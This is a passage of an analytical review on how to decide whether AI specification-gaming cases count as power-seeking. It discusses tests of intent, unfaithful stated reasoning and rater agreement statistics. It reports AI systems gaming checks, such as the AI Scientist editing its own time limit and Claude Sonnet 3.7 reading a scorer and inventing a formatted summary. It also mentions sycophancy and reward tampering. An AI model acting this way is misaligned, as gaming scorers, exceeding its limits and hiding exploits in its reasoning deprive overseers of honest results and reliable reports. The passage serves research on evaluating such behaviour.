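The last condition is that the agent aimed at the gain, as opposed to training or evolution having selected behaviour that produced it. Ward and colleagues offer a definition that researchers can test. Roughly, an agent that follows policy π intends an outcome if some other policy π′ would have been at least as good for it, had the outcome been guaranteed:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with the outcome fixed as it would be under π].

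U is the agent's utility, or how much it values the result. The full definition also covers agents with several reasons for acting. To exclude side effects, it requires the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the inequality.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to him, the garage is worth 20 and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage gives him 100 − 20 = 80, and leaving it alone gives him 0. If he were certain to receive the payment anyway, he would do better to leave the garage alone (100 rather than 80), so he intended to get the payment. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still do better to burn the garage (80 rather than 0), so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

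Researchers rarely know what an AI system values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which researchers guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had always trained with the coin at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of it, it still ran to the far right, so getting the coin wasn't its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course for the coin.

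The same test would work on the AI Scientist. Researchers could give it four hours from the start and see whether it still edited the time limit. If it did, getting four hours would not be its reason for the edit.

But a change in behaviour can have other causes. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the dangerous content easier to notice. Ward and colleagues point out that someone applying their test naively would instead conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

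The test must also use the finished system, without further training or selection. If someone restored and protected GenProg's target files and reran the whole evolutionary process, it would produce different programs. That would show that evolution responds to its scoring rule, not that any program aimed to delete files.

This condition excludes the three evolved cases (the offspring-eating organisms, the memory-exhausting program and GenProg) unless someone can show that the individual organism or program adapted its behaviour. The moved table, the removed ramps and the simulated hand are undecided, because nobody has reported a suitable test. Murphy's Tetris program meets the condition in a minimal sense, since it compared possible futures and picked one in which it didn't lose. The four cases involving language models are the strongest candidates.

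Whether sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, counts as power-seeking can depend on this condition. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes Victoria Krakovna, who said in an interview with the research group AI Impacts that sycophancy could count because a model builds influence with users by agreeing with them. But she thought it was "probably more of a heuristic that is just somehow reinforced than intentional power-seeking". Hadshar suggests that the model may simply be imitating its training data.

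If influence over users counts as control, sycophancy is a form of acquisition, though probably not if the aim condition is also required. One could test whether sycophancy meets that condition by assuring a model that its user will trust it and rate it highly whatever it says. If the model kept flattering the user, the flattery would look more like a habit. If it stopped, that would be some evidence of an aim, though the assurance might also have made the model more candid for other reasons.

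The summary of AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* adds that she finds it hard to tell a system that pursues a goal from one that follows learned heuristics, and power-seeking from rational action. These difficulties are good reasons to report whether a system aimed at a gain separately from whether it made one. A habit of winning users' trust can give a system influence even if the system never aimed at it.

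### What a model's stated reasoning can establish

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer. If this reasoning includes a plan that the model then carries out, the plan is useful evidence of the model's aims, particularly if it mentions the gain and what the gain is for. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence about those aims.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes explicit reward hacking, which is visible in a model's output, from implicit reward hacking, where the model gives plausible but fabricated reasoning that hides the exploit from anyone who reads only the reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues describe research in which models received hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the reasoning mentioned them in only 20 to 30 percent of cases. The written reasoning may not describe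 the process that produced the answer, so the omission doesn't prove that a model is hiding something.

Stated reasoning can also make comparisons between models misleading. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that after reinforcement learning, models more often mentioned ways to score highly. They could not tell whether the models reasoned about scoring more or only wrote that reasoning down more. Most of the companies whose models they tested provided only summaries of the reasoning or withheld it entirely.

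A model's actions can sometimes provide the missing evidence. In the setting with the empty task file, Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the scoring script, which checked only the format of each answer. It then invented a summary of the missing article in the right format. This sequence suggests that the model used what it learned about the scorer, regardless of its stated reasoning. A comparison with runs where the model couldn't read the script would be stronger evidence.

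### Hadshar's finding under different rules

Hadshar reviewed specification gaming and misaligned power-seeking separately, and found strong evidence of specification gaming but no public example of misaligned power-seeking. For power-seeking she used Carlsmith's definition, which requires active efforts to gain and maintain power in ways the designers didn't intend, because of problems with the system's objectives. Her database drew heavily on Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples, so the choice of classification rule determines whether much of that material counts as evidence of specification gaming alone or of power-seeking as well.

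Nine of the thirteen cases predate her review. The exceptions are o1-preview, the AI Scientist, the chess study and the Hugging Face incident.

| Rule | Of the 9 earlier cases | Of all 13 | Would it have changed her finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test | 7 | 11 | Yes |
| All tests | 0 | 0, or 1 at most | No |
| Label for a useful gain | 1 | 4 | Only if energy in a simulation counts as power |
| Label for influence over reward | 2 | 2, with 2 open | Only if control over a scorer counts as power |
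| Useful gain that the agent aimed at | 0 | Up to 3 | No |

The "any test" rule would have raised the number of power-seeking examples from zero to seven, but only by counting cases such as the moved table. The labels for lasting changes and losses to others would not have changed the finding by themselves, because an agent can cause either without gaining power.

The last rule in the table is the closest to Carlsmith's definition, and Hadshar's finding still holds under it. The only earlier case with a generally useful gain is Yaeger's organisms, and evolution selected their behaviour. Hadshar also acknowledged that learning agents had shown power-seeking in toy environments, but said that there were no convincing examples in the real world. Yaeger's organisms were simulated, so they would not have been a real-world example.

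The same rule could give a different answer now, because o1-preview, the AI Scientist and the Hugging Face agents all gained something generally useful and may have aimed to. Adding the permission condition would leave only the AI Scientist and the Hugging Face agents. Researchers still classify the chess study differently. Summerfield and colleagues discuss it under power-seeking, while Uuk and colleagues use it as evidence of reward hacking.

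### Checking that raters agree

Before anyone relies on these labels, at least two people should apply them to the same cases, using written definitions and identical case descriptions. They should not see each other's answers until they have all finished. The descriptions should avoid phrases such as "learned to fool", which suggest what the system was aiming for. The organisers should publish every answer, not only a summary figure such as Cohen's kappa.

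Uuk and colleagues provide a worked example. Their 19 studies covered eight properties, including reward hacking, strategic deception and self-preservation. Some studies covered more than one property, giving 25 study-property pairs. For each pair, three raters judged whether the study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the important aspects, and whether its results would carry over to real use. The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority score became the consensus.

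Fixed rules then turned the three consensus scores into a verdict. Any "insufficient" score made a study speculative. Otherwise, the property was rated weakly plausible or weakly implausible if most scores were "caution", and highly plausible or highly implausible if most were "reasonable". The study's findings determined whether the rating was plausible or implausible.

The verdict of "weakly plausible" on reward hacking was based on the chess study and on Denison and colleagues' reward-tampering experiment. All three raters gave the Denison experiment "caution" throughout. Two raters scored the chess study "reasonable" as a measure of reward hacking, and one scored it "insufficient". Uuk and colleagues estimate that stricter raters would have lowered the verdict to "speculative" and that more generous raters would have left it unchanged.

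Over all 75 scores, the raters were unanimous on 45, split two to one on 29, and gave three different answers on one. A unanimous score contains three pairs of raters who agree, and a two-to-one split contains one such pair out of three. The share of agreeing pairs is therefore

P_o = (45 + 29/3)/75 ≈ 0.73.

Fleiss' kappa extends the correction for chance to more than two raters. Of the 225 individual ratings, 177 were "caution" and the other two scores occurred 24 times each. Two ratings drawn at random from this pool would match with probability

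P_e = (177/225)² + 2 × (24/225)² ≈ 0.64,

which gives κ = (0.73 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.24 with unrounded figures. Uuk and colleagues describe this as fair agreement. They also report Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that is less sensitive to one score being very common. It estimates chance agreement at only 0.18 here, so the same ratings give 0.67, which they call substantial agreement.

Both figures are correct, but either one alone is misleading. The counts show that raters nearly always reached a majority, but also that this was easy when almost four-fifths of all ratings were "caution". The raters were also not completely independent. They scored separately, but all could see some of the same AI-generated assessments of the studies, and Uuk and colleagues did not strictly prevent these from influencing their scores.

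### Reliable labels and valid labels

A label is reliable if different raters give it to the same cases, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Raters could all agree that the simulated arm left the table in a new place. That would make "lasting change" a reliable label, but not a valid one for acquisition.

Summerfield and colleagues give an older example. In the early twentieth century, crowds watched a horse called Clever Hans tap out the answers to arithmetic problems. The observations were reliable, since observers could all agree that he gave the right answer. But the conclusion that he could do arithmetic was invalid, because he was responding to his trainer, who unknowingly breathed out when Hans should respond. Testing Hans with a trainer who didn't know the answer would have revealed the mistake, but counting the taps more carefully would not.

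The labels for acquisition need similar controls. Raters should also classify ordinary behaviour, such as an AI Scientist run that finishes within two hours, without knowing which cases involve gaming. If they often label ordinary work a "useful gain", the label is too broad. Researchers could also check whether a label predicts later behaviour. For example, they could take a system that gained access while gaming one task and give it a different task where the same access would help. If the system used the access again, that would support the claim that the gain was useful beyond the original task.

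The labels that raters apply most reliably may not be the most valid. Raters should find it fairly easy to agree on whether a file changed or whether someone had stated a limit. They will probably disagree more about what counts as a plausible range of goals or what a system aimed at, although these judgments are closer to what people mean by power-seeking. Dropping the difficult labels would raise agreement but make the classification less useful.

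There is no independent record of which of the thirteen cases are acquisition, so nobody can check a combination rule against the right answers. Uuk and colleagues had the same problem because there is no independent standard for how plausible loss of control is. They published their rules and tested how much their verdicts changed with stricter or more generous scoring. Anyone classifying specification gaming can do the same by publishing the separate test labels and the acquisition count under more than one rule.
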